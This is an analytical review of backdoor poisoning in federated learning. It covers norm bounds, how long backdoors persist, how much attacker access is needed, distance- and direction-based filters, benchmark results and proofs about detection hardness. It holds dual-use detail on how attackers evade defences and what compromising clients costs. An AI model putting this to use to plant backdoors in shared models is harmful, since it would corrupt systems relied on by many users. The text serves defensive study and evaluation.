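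In the toy model, honest data raises $r$. With a bound of 1 and 30 clients, an attacker present in every round fails once honest training undoes a thirtieth of the progress per round, or about 3%. This suggests that a modest but steady supply of correct examples could stop the attack when a bound is also in place. Wang and colleagues apparently tested honest data without a norm bound, so their results do not show how well the two work together. Lycklama and colleagues tested the two extremes under a bound, with many honest holders for common targets and practically none for rare ones. These experiments did not test a case in between, such as a group of a few hundred people among a million clients.

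### How long the backdoor lasts

Slow forgetting lets small steps add up and keeps the backdoor working after the attacker has left. In the toy model, progress on a common target with $r = 0.5$ falls to about 3% of its value within five rounds of the attacker's departure, while progress on a rare target with $r = 0.005$ takes 139 rounds to fall by half. If the attacker continues for 72 rounds under a bound of 1, $s$ reaches about 2, and the backdoor works for roughly another 140 rounds after the attacker leaves.

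The rare 7s backdoor of Lycklama and colleagues lasted at least 200 rounds. This and other experimental evidence on persistence comes mainly from backdoors that an attacker planted in one round with no bound in force. Honest clients have no more data to correct a backdoor that an attacker builds up gradually under a bound, so it should also fade slowly. But it may sit in different weights, and its persistence would also depend on how far the attacker went past the point where it began to work.

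Honest training did eventually overwrite the noise backdoor, although no honest client had anything like random noise to train on. A model can forget a planted answer without training on examples that contradict it, because some of the weight changes from learning other things disturb that answer. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would have the same effect.

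Some attacks, such as Neurotoxin, are designed to slow this forgetting. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, making the targeted inputs resemble genuine members of the attacker's chosen class in the model's internal features, so that honest training is less likely to separate them again. The researchers report that their backdoor still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, while conventional ones lasted 100 to 200 rounds. Their attacker controls one client for a limited number of rounds.

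The attack's designers reported these results, which concern inputs to which the attacker adds a trigger rather than naturally rare ones. Still, any method that slows forgetting also makes a norm bound less effective. If $r$ in the toy model falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, the bound needed to stop the attack falls from 0.15 to 0.015.

### Would a tighter bound also block honest learning?

In the toy model, the server can always stop the attack by making the bound tight enough. But Lycklama and colleagues argue that a norm bound cannot prevent an attack on the tail of the data without undermining the model's ability to learn unusual examples.

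Suppose one honest client in every round holds a rare fact, such as a correctly labelled biplane, and puts as much of its update into teaching the model that fact as the attacker puts into the false label. The same equation then applies to both clients, so with $r = 0.005$, a bound of 0.15 stops the honest client as well as the attacker. The server cannot make an exception, because secure aggregation hides both updates from it, and the length of an update does not reveal whether its labels are true.

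An honest client with a rare fact is usually in a worse position, because it doesn't take part in every round and most of its update concerns its ordinary data. In the digit experiments, the server picked 30 of 3,383 clients each round, so each client would be picked about once every 113 rounds on average. Clipping shrinks the whole update by the same factor, including the small part that carries the rare fact.

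Two things could nevertheless let honest learning survive a bound that stops the attacker:

- A correct label is often easier to learn than a false one. A model that knows aeroplanes in general may already lean towards the right answer for a Southwest plane, while the attacker has to overturn that answer. If the honest fact in the toy model needs progress of only 0.3, a bound of 0.1 stops the backdoor, whose ceiling is 0.67, and the fact still gets through after 120 rounds. With a bound of 1 it would have taken 10.
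- Several honest clients may hold similar examples. If two in every round teach the same fact, progress has a ceiling of 2 under a bound of 0.15, and the model learns the fact after 139 rounds instead of 16 with a bound of 1.

In both cases the tight bound makes honest learning much slower but doesn't prevent it. It also slows everything else the model has to learn. The toy model assumes the quantities that determine whether there is a useful gap between the bound that stops the attack and the bound that stops honest learning.

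Feldman's theory does not settle the question either. It quantifies the accuracy lost by capping each example's memorisation score, but a norm bound imposes no such cap. A client that takes part often enough can get its example memorised through many small updates, which is how the attack works.

So the claim needs to be measured directly, and no published experiment seems to have done this. Lycklama and colleagues tested bounds that were too tight and reported slower training on the main task, but they did not report how well the model learned correctly labelled rare inputs.

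The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) found that clipping reduced accuracy only slightly when clients' data were alike and more when they differed. The best accuracy on handwritten characters fell by 0.10% for one network and by 3.60% for another. Holders of rare data are one kind of unusual client, so this gives some support to the claim. But the figures are averages over all inputs, and a large loss on a small group would barely change them. Wang and colleagues did measure accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes, but while increasing the noise added to the model, not while tightening a bound.

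Research on privacy is more relevant here. User-level differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about any one person by clipping each user's update and adding noise. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) describes this procedure for models that predict the next word. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) found that models trained with this kind of guarantee did not memorise unusual phrases, even when the researchers had inserted them thousands of times across the data of more than a hundred users.

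This is good for privacy but could be bad for people with rare data, because a phrase that a hundred people really use could be equally hard for the model to learn. The experiment combined clipping with noise, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from clipping. The inserted phrases were also artificial, and rare phrases that resemble ordinary language may be easier for a model to learn.

More recent work has the same limitation. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy et al. (2026) adapted language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to medicine, law and finance. They found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed, reduced memorisation. It could also be combined with clipping and noise while maintaining performance. But good overall performance in medicine does not show that the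 model learned the rare cases.

A direct test would need two sets of runs. In one, an attacker would teach the model a false label for a rare group of inputs. In the other, honest clients would teach it the correct label for the same group, with the same number of examples in the same training rounds. The experimenters would tighten the bound step by step in both and measure accuracy on new members of the group. If honest learning failed at about the same bound as the backdoor, Lycklama and colleagues would be right. If honest learning still worked at noticeably tighter bounds, a server could choose a bound between the two points of failure, though training would be slower.

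## How much access the attacker needs

The attacks that got past a norm bound all relied on repeated participation. Lycklama and colleagues placed a compromised client in every round, and Wang and colleagues placed one in every tenth round of their defence tests. In a large real system, the server picks clients at random, often from millions, so an attacker cannot choose when to take part. This is the main objection to the attack's importance, and Lycklama and colleagues raise it in their own paper. They judge that an attacker would have to compromise more than 1% of all clients to take part persistently. In a large deployment that means hundreds of thousands of devices, so they consider the attack less of a concern for most operators.

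### The odds of selection

Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $\alpha$ of all clients and the server draws $m$ clients at random for a round. Each draw misses the attacker's clients with probability $1-\alpha$, so

$$\Pr[\text{at least one compromised client}] = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

| Share of clients compromised | Chance per round, 100 clients drawn | Chance per round, 1,000 clients drawn |
|---|---|---|
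| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Without a norm bound, a single-shot attack can plant a backdoor if the attacker is selected just once. If 100 clients are drawn per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients has a 99.3% chance of being selected at least once within 500 rounds.

Taking part in every round is far harder. The backdoor on rare 7s took about 75 rounds to reach 50% accuracy, and an attacker with 1% of clients has practically no chance of being drawn in all 75 when the server draws 100 clients each time. But the attack doesn't strictly require taking part in every round. When the attacker misses one, it loses one chance to reinforce the backdoor, and the model forgets a little of it.

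### What share is enough?

The toy model from the previous section can cover random selection. If the server draws $k$ compromised clients in a round, they push the backdoor forward by $kB/m$ together, where $B$ is the norm bound. On average $k$ is $\alpha m$, so the average push is

$$\alpha m \cdot \frac{B}{m} = \alpha B$$

In federated learning, the number of clients per round does not change the attacker's average influence on the model, because a larger round is more likely to include the attacker but dilutes each of the attacker's updates more.

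Average progress then levels off at $\alpha B/r$, where $r$ is again the fraction that honest training undoes per round. To reach 1, the point where the backdoor works, the attacker needs $\alpha > r/B$. For the rare target used earlier, with $r = 0.005$ and a bound of 1, the threshold is 0.5% of clients:

| Share of clients compromised | Level at which progress stops | Rounds until the backdoor works, on average |
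|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | never |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | never |
| 0.6% | 1.2 | 358 |
| 1% | 2 | 139 |
| 5% | 10 | 22 |

Below the threshold, neither more rounds nor chance variation helps the attacker. With 0.1% of clients compromised and 100 drawn per round, progress fluctuates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it practically never gets near 1. Halving the bound doubles the required share of compromised clients to 1%. For the common target, with $r = 0.5$, the attacker would need to compromise half of all clients.

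The threshold is only as reliable as the value of $r$, which is invented. If honest training erased the backdoor ten times more slowly, 0.05% of clients would be enough.

An experiment on untargeted attacks supports the cancellation of $m$. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of clients per round while keeping 1% of all clients malicious, and found no noticeable change in the damage. The exception was model poisoning against plain averaging with no defence. In that case a single unbounded update can wreck the model, so the damage depends on the chance that at least one malicious client is drawn, which is higher in larger rounds.

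The calculation also assumes that the server weights all clients equally. Federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples, which the client can misreport. In a round of 100 clients, one that reports 100 times as many examples as each of the others gets about half the total weight. A norm bound doesn't limit this weight, so the server also has to cap the number of examples it credits to each client. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was highly effective against untargeted data poisoning.

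### Attacks at lower frequencies

Wang and colleagues used two setups to test how often an attacker has to take part. In one, the attacker took part on a fixed schedule, ranging from every round to once in 100 rounds. In the other, the attacker controlled between 0.5% and 5% of all clients and took part whenever one of them was randomly selected. In their task with 200 clients, 0.5% is a single client.

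Less frequent attacks planted the backdoor more slowly in both settings, but Wang and colleagues report that even a very infrequent attacker gradually succeeded if training went on long enough. They summarise the requirement as control of 0.5 to 1% of clients.

The claim about very infrequent attackers conflicts with the toy model, in which an attacker below the threshold never succeeds. One possible explanation is that each push was larger than a norm bound would allow, since Wang and colleagues describe no such bound in these runs. Another is that real forgetting is slower than the toy model assumes. Forgetting may also slow down during training, because honest clients in most of the tasks lowered their learning rate by 0.2% per round, to about 14% of its starting value after 1,000 rounds. A data-poisoning attacker follows the same schedule, so its pushes weaken too, but an attacker who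 controls the training can ignore the schedule.

Their tests with a norm bound are more useful for judging the 1% figure. With ten clients per round, one attacker in every tenth round supplies one update in 100, the same share that an attacker with 1% of all clients would supply on average. In the digit task, which has 30 clients per round, the same schedule corresponds to only 0.33%. In both cases, attackers who controlled the training got their backdoors past the bound.

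The 1% figure from Lycklama and colleagues is not a measured threshold. Their continuous attackers supplied one update in 30 or one in 40 (3.3% or 2.5% of clients). The results from 2020 suggest a smaller share can work, at least under a bound that was not especially tight. In a system with ten million phones, 0.33% is still 33,000 phones.

### More attackers or more updates?

In a well-known kind of attack, several malicious clients split an artificial trigger. Each client trains on one piece of the pattern, and the finished model responds to the whole. Earlier work reported that this works better than a single attacker using the complete trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that the comparison changed both how the trigger was used and the number of attackers.

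They separated the two effects in 875 training runs. In the main runs, the server drew 10 of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. They compared one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers with the complete trigger, and four attackers with one piece of the trigger each. On average, the server would draw a lone attacker about 20 times and four attackers a total of about 80 times.

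Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every repetition of all 30 comparisons. The average gains ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points and were largest with 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed backdoor accuracy by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning. Splitting helped mostly when the pieces were far apart in the image.

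The extra attackers mattered mainly because they sent more malicious updates. In a separate test with scaled-up updates and no norm bound, Lian and colleagues let one attacker inject the complete trigger four times. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the backdoor accuracy was within 6.1 points of the result for four attackers who each injected it once. This fits the toy model, where progress depends on the total push, not on who supplies it. An attacker with few clients can therefore compensate by taking part more often, if the server selects those clients often enough.

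The gains from adding attackers may be somewhat overestimated, because Lian and colleagues tuned the length of the attackers' local training for the group of four and did not retune it for the lone attacker.

The study also included a test with clipping and a little added noise, which is more relevant to norm bounds. Four of the 100 clients were attackers, and at least one of them was selected in about 35% of rounds. With the complete trigger, the attackers reached 71.5% backdoor accuracy on small photographs and 66.2% on pictures of clothing, but only 0.4% on handwritten digits. So the attack worked on two of three datasets even though the attackers were absent from most rounds. Lian and colleagues used artificially marked inputs and did not test naturally rare ones.

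They also reviewed 19 earlier studies of attacks by several clients. Most reported what share of clients was malicious but not how often those clients took part. In the original split-trigger study, for example, every attacker took part in every round of the repeated attacks on image classifiers. Such a result gives little information about how an attacker with the same share of clients would do if clients were selected at random.

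### What attackers can realistically control

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker on a phone-scale system could compromise at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Model poisoning is harder because the attacker has to break into each device.

Both figures are expert judgements drawn from surveys and from discussions at a Google workshop, not measurements of actual attacks. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way, so they knew such systems well but also had a stake in them.

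Many earlier studies assumed far larger shares. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients, as some studies assumed, would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues list what controlling such a group would involve:

- The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, pay for access to an existing network of infected devices, or build a new one by compromising a popular app.
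- The malicious software would have to escape virus scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices.
- Engineers would have to keep it working as the app and its training tasks changed.

Anyone with these resources could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a very large share of clients, but could probably also control the server, and then no defence run by the server would help.

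Buying 100,000 phones would cost about $2.5 million, and reaching the toy model's threshold of 0.5% would take 5 million phones, or $125 million. But the cost depends on the size of the system, and Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with as few as several thousand clients as phone-scale. In a system with 10,000 clients, 1% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500. An estimate of 0.01% makes sense for Gboard but not for a small app. It also depends on operators being able to keep out fake clients, which would be much cheaper than phones.

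Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy, so their experiments do not establish how much access a backdoor attack needs. With 1% of clients compromised, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under a norm bound. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy under the bound fell by less than 5%. Updates from nearly every honest client counteract untargeted attacks, which is not true of a backdoor on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, but fails as an untargeted attack even on an undefended system.

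### When every participant joins every round

The objection about random selection does not apply to systems with few members. When hospitals or banks train a model together, there are usually no more than 100 of them and all take part in every round, so a single compromised member can attack continuously.

In the toy model, with the same rare target and a bound of 1, a single compromised member plants the backdoor in 11 rounds when there are 10 members, 22 rounds when there are 20, and 139 rounds when there are 100. The attack fails only with 200 or more members.

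Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical in such systems, because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. A member that cheated would risk breaching its contract or facing criminal charges.

They consider data poisoning more plausible, because a hospital's data comes from many patients and a bank's from many customers. They simulated malicious customers spread across 50 members or concentrated in a few, and found no effect on overall accuracy, even with plain averaging. They attribute this to the many honest customers and members outweighing the few malicious ones.

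This explanation is weaker for backdoors on rare inputs, where the honest participants may have nothing relevant to contribute. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar setup, although they designed it to study fairness. They divided a set of photographs among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round, and one attacker trained on mislabelled Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row. With no defence, the backdoor entered the model. The attacker only changed its data, so professionally maintained software would not have prevented this. An employee who could edit the labels in one hospital's records would have the same opportunity.

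Organisations have two advantages over phones. A hospital can inspect its own training data, whereas nobody can inspect the data on millions of private phones. The hospital would still have to notice a few wrong labels on unusual cases. Each member also holds many people's records, so a condition that is rare among patients may still appear at several hospitals. In the toy model with 20 members, honest training would have to undo more than 5% of the attacker's progress each round to stop the backdoor. A few correctly labelled cases at other hospitals might achieve that, depending on how rare the condition is.

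## Finding attackers by comparing updates

A norm bound limits only the length of each update. A server that sees individual updates can also compare them and discard those that lie far from the rest. This requires the operator to give up secure aggregation or run a resource-intensive joint computation under encryption. Wang and colleagues tested three rules of this kind against their backdoors on rare inputs: Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median.

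### Three rules in the plane

Krum keeps only one update per round. The operator first estimates the number $f$ of malicious clients among the $n$ clients in the round. The server then scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and applies the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Wang and colleagues averaged $n - f$ of them.

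The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates. It discards no updates, but each one pulls on the result with the same strength however far away it is.

Suppose a model has two weights. Five honest clients send (2, 1), (1, 1), (3, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and an attacker sends (8, 13). The plain average is (3, 3), well away from every honest update. With $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, each Krum score is the sum of the squared distances to the three nearest other updates. The update (2, 1) scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the other honest updates score 5 each, and the attacker's scores 506. Krum therefore returns (2, 1). Multi-Krum drops the attacker's update and averages the other five, which also gives (2, 1). The geometric median is (2, 1) too, because the pulls of the other four honest updates cancel and the attacker's pull is not strong enough to move the result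 away from (2, 1).

Suppose the attacker sends (2, 1.2) instead. The squared distances to its three nearest neighbours give this update a score of 0.04 + 0.64 + 1.04 = 1.72, while the honest update (2, 1) scores 2.04. Krum therefore picks the attacker's update and discards all five honest ones. The plain average would have been about (2, 1.03), which reduces the attacker's extra 0.2 in the second weight to 0.03, whereas Krum applies it in full. Multi-Krum also does worse than the average, because it drops the honest update (2, 0) and returns (2, 1.24).

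### Results against rare-input backdoors

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one attacker took part in every tenth round. The table shows whether each rule kept the backdoor out.

| Attack | Krum | Multi-Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, photographs | yes | yes | no |
| Data poisoning, tweets | yes | no | no |
| Model poisoning, carefully tuned | no | no | no |

Training on mislabelled data tends to change a client's model a lot, so Krum and Multi-Krum usually reject the resulting update. In the tweet task, the malicious update was apparently unusual enough for Krum to reject, but not for Multi-Krum, which rejects far fewer updates. The geometric median only slowed attackers who changed only their data, and they still planted the backdoor by taking part in training often.

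To get past these three rules, attackers who controlled the training had to keep their model closer to the shared one than the clipping bound required, so comparison restricts an attacker more than clipping does. Wang and colleagues argue that such an attacker can always succeed, because it can train its model to resemble honest ones. They do not prove this, and a model that stays very close to honest ones is harder to backdoor.

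Krum even strengthened the attack in some runs. Under plain averaging, an attacker who wants to replace the shared model has to scale up its update to offset the honest ones. But when Krum selects the malicious update, no honest updates dilute it, so the attacker replaces the model without scaling.

### Who else Krum rejects

An honest client with rare data also sends unusual updates. To see how Krum and Multi-Krum treat such clients, Wang and colleagues divided the pictures of Southwest planes among the attacker and ten honest clients, then recorded whose updates each rule accepted.

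Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. The task had 200 clients, so a random choice would have picked one of the ten honest holders about once in 20 rounds. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted such updates, but only when several honest holders took part in the same round. Their updates were probably close to one another, which lowers their scores. When ten of the 200 clients are drawn at random, two or more of the ten holders take part in only about 8% of rounds.

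Wang and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in their experiment with 90 clients in every round and an attacker who mislabelled Southwest planes. The clients had equal shares of the ordinary photographs, but one honest client also held 588 pictures of planes from another carrier, WOW Airlines, correctly labelled "aeroplane". The measure of fairness was the accuracy-parity ratio:

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

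$p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the shared model's lowest and highest accuracies on any one client's data. The ratio $p_{\min}/p_{\max}$ is 1 if the model is equally accurate for all clients and 0 if it gets everything wrong for one of them.

Krum kept the backdoor out of the model, but the model did badly on the WOW planes and the ratio was poor. With no defence, the ratio was better because the client with the WOW planes could contribute, but the attacker could too, and the model learned the backdoor.

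The ratio depends heavily on that one client. Each client had about 556 ordinary photographs, so the WOW planes made up just over half of this client's data. If the model got 80% of ordinary photographs right and every WOW plane wrong, the client's accuracy would be about 39% and the ratio about 0.49. A client with ten rare pictures would hardly have changed the ratio.

It is also somewhat uncertain why Krum rejected this client. The client had twice as much data as the others, and Wang and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that clients with more data send longer updates, so Krum may have rejected it partly for the amount of its data and partly for the data's rarity. Krum also discards 89 of 90 updates in every round. This does little harm when the discarded clients hold the same kind of pictures as the selected one, but anything the model could learn from only one client is lost unless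 Krum selects that client.

### Why honest and planted data look alike

Suppose an honest client and an attacker both hold pictures of Southwest planes, which the honest client labels "aeroplane" and the attacker labels "truck". The server receives only their updates, not the pictures or labels. Both updates differ from the rest, largely because the two clients trained on pictures that no other client has. If the server rejects updates for being unusual, it will accept both or reject both, however strict its rule is.

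Under a strict filter, an honest client with rare data often fares worse than an attacker. An attacker who controls the training can make its update look ordinary, while an honest client follows the prescribed procedure and sends whatever update results. Krum, for example, rejected honest clients with rare data and accepted a careful attacker.

Filters that search for the backdoor itself have a similar problem. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of clients that exchange models directly, without a server. In its method, each client checks a neighbour's model by searching for a small pattern of pixels that makes the model give one particular answer. But a client whose data comes mostly from one class sends a model that leans towards that class, which the check can wrongly flag as a backdoor. Used alone, the check kept backdoor accuracy low but greatly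 reduced main-task accuracy when clients' data differed a lot.

Biswas and colleagues then had several clients check the same model and compare the patterns they found. The patterns resemble one another if the model contains a planted trigger, but look random and differ from client to client in a false alarm. With this comparison, backdoor accuracy fell from over 70% to below 7%, and main-task accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of that of a defence that knew who the attackers were. Agreement between clients can thus separate honest data from planted data when the attacker adds a patch to images. Naturally rare targets, such as Southwest planes, carry no such patch, so it is not obvious how the method would extend to them.

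### Comparing directions

Several recent filters compare the directions of updates but not their lengths. They use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two updates. It is 0 for updates that point the same way and 1 for updates at right angles. Scaling an update up or down doesn't change this distance, so an attacker cannot hide from these filters by shrinking its update to fit a norm bound.

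Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, built a filter of this kind on an earlier one from 2025 called Scope. In each round the server does the following:

1. It normalises the updates and raises the size of every entry to a power, keeping the sign, so that large entries stand out more. It uses a high power when the updates point in similar directions and a power near 1 when they are spread out.
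2. It finds a small core of clients whose updates lie closest in direction to everyone else's, and averages them.
3. It keeps a fixed number of updates that point most nearly in the direction of that average, and combines the original versions of these.

Raising an update's entries to a power makes small differences in direction larger. For example, the updates (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine distance of 0.20. Squaring the entries gives (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), and the distance rises to 0.53. The server uses a lower power when updates are already spread out, because a high power would also push honest clients with unusual data away from the rest.

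Hu and colleagues tested their filter against Wang and colleagues' model-poisoning attack on rare inputs. The server drew 20 of 200 clients in each round, and the clients' data were uneven.

| Defence | Photographs: backdoor accuracy | Photographs: main-task accuracy | Digits: backdoor accuracy | Digits: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 99.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.7% | 85.9% | 30.0% | 97.4% |
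| Scope | 5.1% | 85.1% | 16.1% | 98.4% |
| FAROS | 2.7% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 98.8% |

The exact figures are unreliable. The paper's text gives FAROS 4.67% on photographs and 5.78% on digits, and gives Scope 6.12% on digits, so FAROS's lead over Scope on digits is either 12 points or less than one. Both direction-based filters still did far better than Multi-Krum on photographs. This suggests that the direction of malicious updates can reveal them even when they stay close to the shared model.

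Comparison by distance also backfired against another attack in the same study, in which the attacker trains its model with a penalty for moving away from the shared one. The attack reached 13.9% backdoor accuracy on photographs with no defence and 26.8% with Multi-Krum, though the paper's text gives the second figure as 46.8%.

None of the three attacks in the study was designed to defeat a filter based on direction, so an attacker who knows the rule may do better. The study also did not measure how much the filter harms honest clients with rare data. FAROS keeps a fixed number of updates, and unless that number covers every client in the round, it rejects those whose updates point in the most unusual directions, even when every client is honest.

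### Rare inputs in the *BackFed* benchmark

Filter designers usually test their methods on attacks they chose themselves. The benchmark *BackFed* runs many attacks and defences under the same conditions, including backdoors on rare inputs. Its attacker controls 10% of all clients, which are selected at random like any others, and attacks for 300 rounds after the model has converged. That share is far more than an attacker could plausibly control in a large phone system, but random selection is more realistic than having an attacker in every round.

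The table gives backdoor accuracy on rare inputs, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column comes from separate training runs without an attacker.

| Defence | Photographs: backdoor accuracy | Handwritten characters: backdoor accuracy | Handwritten characters: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Clipping | 46.8% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Geometric median | 54.0% | 96.5% | 68.9% |
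| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 14.5% | 95.0% | 10.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

Clipping made almost no difference on either dataset, and the backdoor worked slightly better with the geometric median than with plain averaging. Krum helped somewhat on photographs but not on characters.

The two lowest figures come with a large loss of accuracy. The robust learning rate reverses the model's movement on weights that clients' updates push in opposing directions. It blocked the backdoor, but the model learned to recognise few characters, and reversing disputed changes may well erase rare knowledge from honest clients too. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates point in similar directions, on the assumption that attackers resemble one another. FAROS relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that honest clients resemble one another. With no attacker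 present, FoolsGold reduced main-task accuracy on characters to about 10%.

*BackFed* also records how many malicious updates each filter caught. The researchers told Multi-Krum how many malicious updates each round contained, which a real server would not know. On photographs, it caught 83.5% of the updates that carried the rare-input backdoor, yet backdoor accuracy still reached 35.4%. These figures fit an attack in which the missed updates accumulate over many rounds. The paper's text says that Multi-Krum pushed this backdoor below 20%, but its results table doesn't support that.

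On handwritten characters, Multi-Krum rejected mostly honest updates and caught only 2.1% of the malicious ones. Discarding the same number of updates at random would have caught at least 10%. The malicious updates must therefore have been more typical than those of many honest clients, each of whom is one writer with their own handwriting.

Most newer filters did no better on photographs. Backdoor accuracy was 49.7% with DeepSight, which examines the models' internals for signs of a backdoor, and 58.0% with FLAME, which clusters the updates before clipping them and adding noise. BackdoorIndicator lowered it to 24.4%. But on handwritten characters, its false-alarm rate was 99.1% in rounds with no attacker, and main-task accuracy was 61.3%.

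### The effect of uneven data

Multi-Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together, so it should do worse as clients' data become less alike. *BackFed* lists uneven data among its criteria but reports its photograph results at only one level of unevenness. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares even and uneven data directly. It tested 13 defences in networks without a server, where each of 20 clients exchanged models with ten others in every round and 15% of the clients were malicious.

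The table gives the highest backdoor accuracy that any honest client's model reached on a task with 43 traffic sign classes. All three attacks add a trigger to images. Neurotoxin is built to slow forgetting, while A3FL and IBA optimise the trigger.

| Defence | Neurotoxin, even data | Neurotoxin, uneven data | A3FL, even data | A3FL, uneven data | IBA, even data | IBA, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
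| Clipping | 35.7% | 29.1% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 6.0% | 77.3% | 4.9% | 85.1% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 36.4% | 10.0% | 67.9% |

Multi-Krum was by far the better defence with even data, but it was worse than clipping against all three attacks when the data were uneven. Clipping treats each update separately, so it hardly depends on how alike the clients are. Even so, its results on ordinary photographs were 1 to 15 percentage points worse with uneven data. No defence kept IBA below 67% on those photographs, with even or uneven data.

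Strict filtering also reduced accuracy for some honest clients. On traffic signs, with uneven data and the Neurotoxin attack, the least accurate honest client's model was 79.5% accurate under UBAR, which filters neighbours by distance and then by their error on local data, compared with 93.7% under clipping.

These numbers vary between parts of the paper. In separate runs, Bouchiha and colleagues varied how uneven the traffic-sign data was and report that FLAME held A3FL to between 3% and 6% at every level. The main results give 36.4% for the same attack at one of those levels. A shorter attack might explain the gap, but the size of the effect on FLAME is uncertain.

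Filtering is harder without a server, because each client sees only its neighbours' models and compares them with its own, which poisoned models gradually contaminate. In a test of the Neurotoxin attack that used a central server and sensor data on human activity, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at about 16 to 21%, while clipping was among the defences that failed. The results in *BackDFL* show how uneven data affects filters in general, but not how well filters would work against a backdoor such as the airline one, because none of its attacks targets naturally rare inputs.

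### How hard is a backdoor to find?

A server could examine the averaged model for backdoors instead of judging clients. Wang and colleagues give two theoretical results to show that this is difficult.

A defender has a ReLU network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answers, and wants to check exactly whether they differ on any input whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a quick method.

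The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or not C", into a network. The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. It then adds up the results, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and replaces negative totals with 0. The correct function $g$ is always 0.

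The input (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses above, so the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. The input (1, 1, 1) satisfies only "A or B or C", so the network outputs 1 − 1 = 0. The "backdoor" is any input that solves the puzzle. Inputs between 0 and 1 add no new cases, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A fast way to check whether any such network ever differs from 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

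This result has little bearing on ordinary models. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the hard networks here are built to encode 3-SAT puzzles. Programs routinely solve many large 3-SAT puzzles, and a trained image classifier could be easier to check than a network built to be difficult. The check is also stricter than a defender needs. It counts a wrong answer on any possible input as a backdoor, even if the input is meaningless noise, so any real classifier would fail. A defender who had the correct function $g$ could use it in place of the model. The result also does not rule out a method that finds most backdoors, or one that uses other clues, such as the updates that produced the model.

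The other result is about searching with gradients. Its proof sketch compares a function that is always 0 with one that differs from it only where the average of $n$ inputs exceeds one half. That threshold is too low to hide the difference, because the average of random inputs between 0 and 1 exceeds it half the time.

The full proof in the appendix keeps the same threshold and derives a probability of at most $e^{-n/2}$ from Hoeffding's inequality, which for such inputs says

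$$\Pr\left[\text{average} \ge \tfrac12 + t\right] \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With a threshold of one half, $t = 0$ and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The printed bound would require $t = \tfrac12$, which means an average of 1, and only the all-ones input reaches that. A threshold of three quarters, or $t = \tfrac14$, fixes the argument. The two functions still differ inside the region, by a quarter at the all-ones input.

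The repaired result shows that a network can contain a hidden region that cannot be found with random inputs or gradients, but not that training produces such networks. The construction works because both functions are flat outside the hidden region. The output of a trained classifier changes almost everywhere, so a search has gradients to follow. Biswas and colleagues use gradients to recover the pixel patches that attackers plant in image classifiers. A patch is easier to find than a rare kind of input, though, because it changes the model's answer on almost any picture the defender already has.

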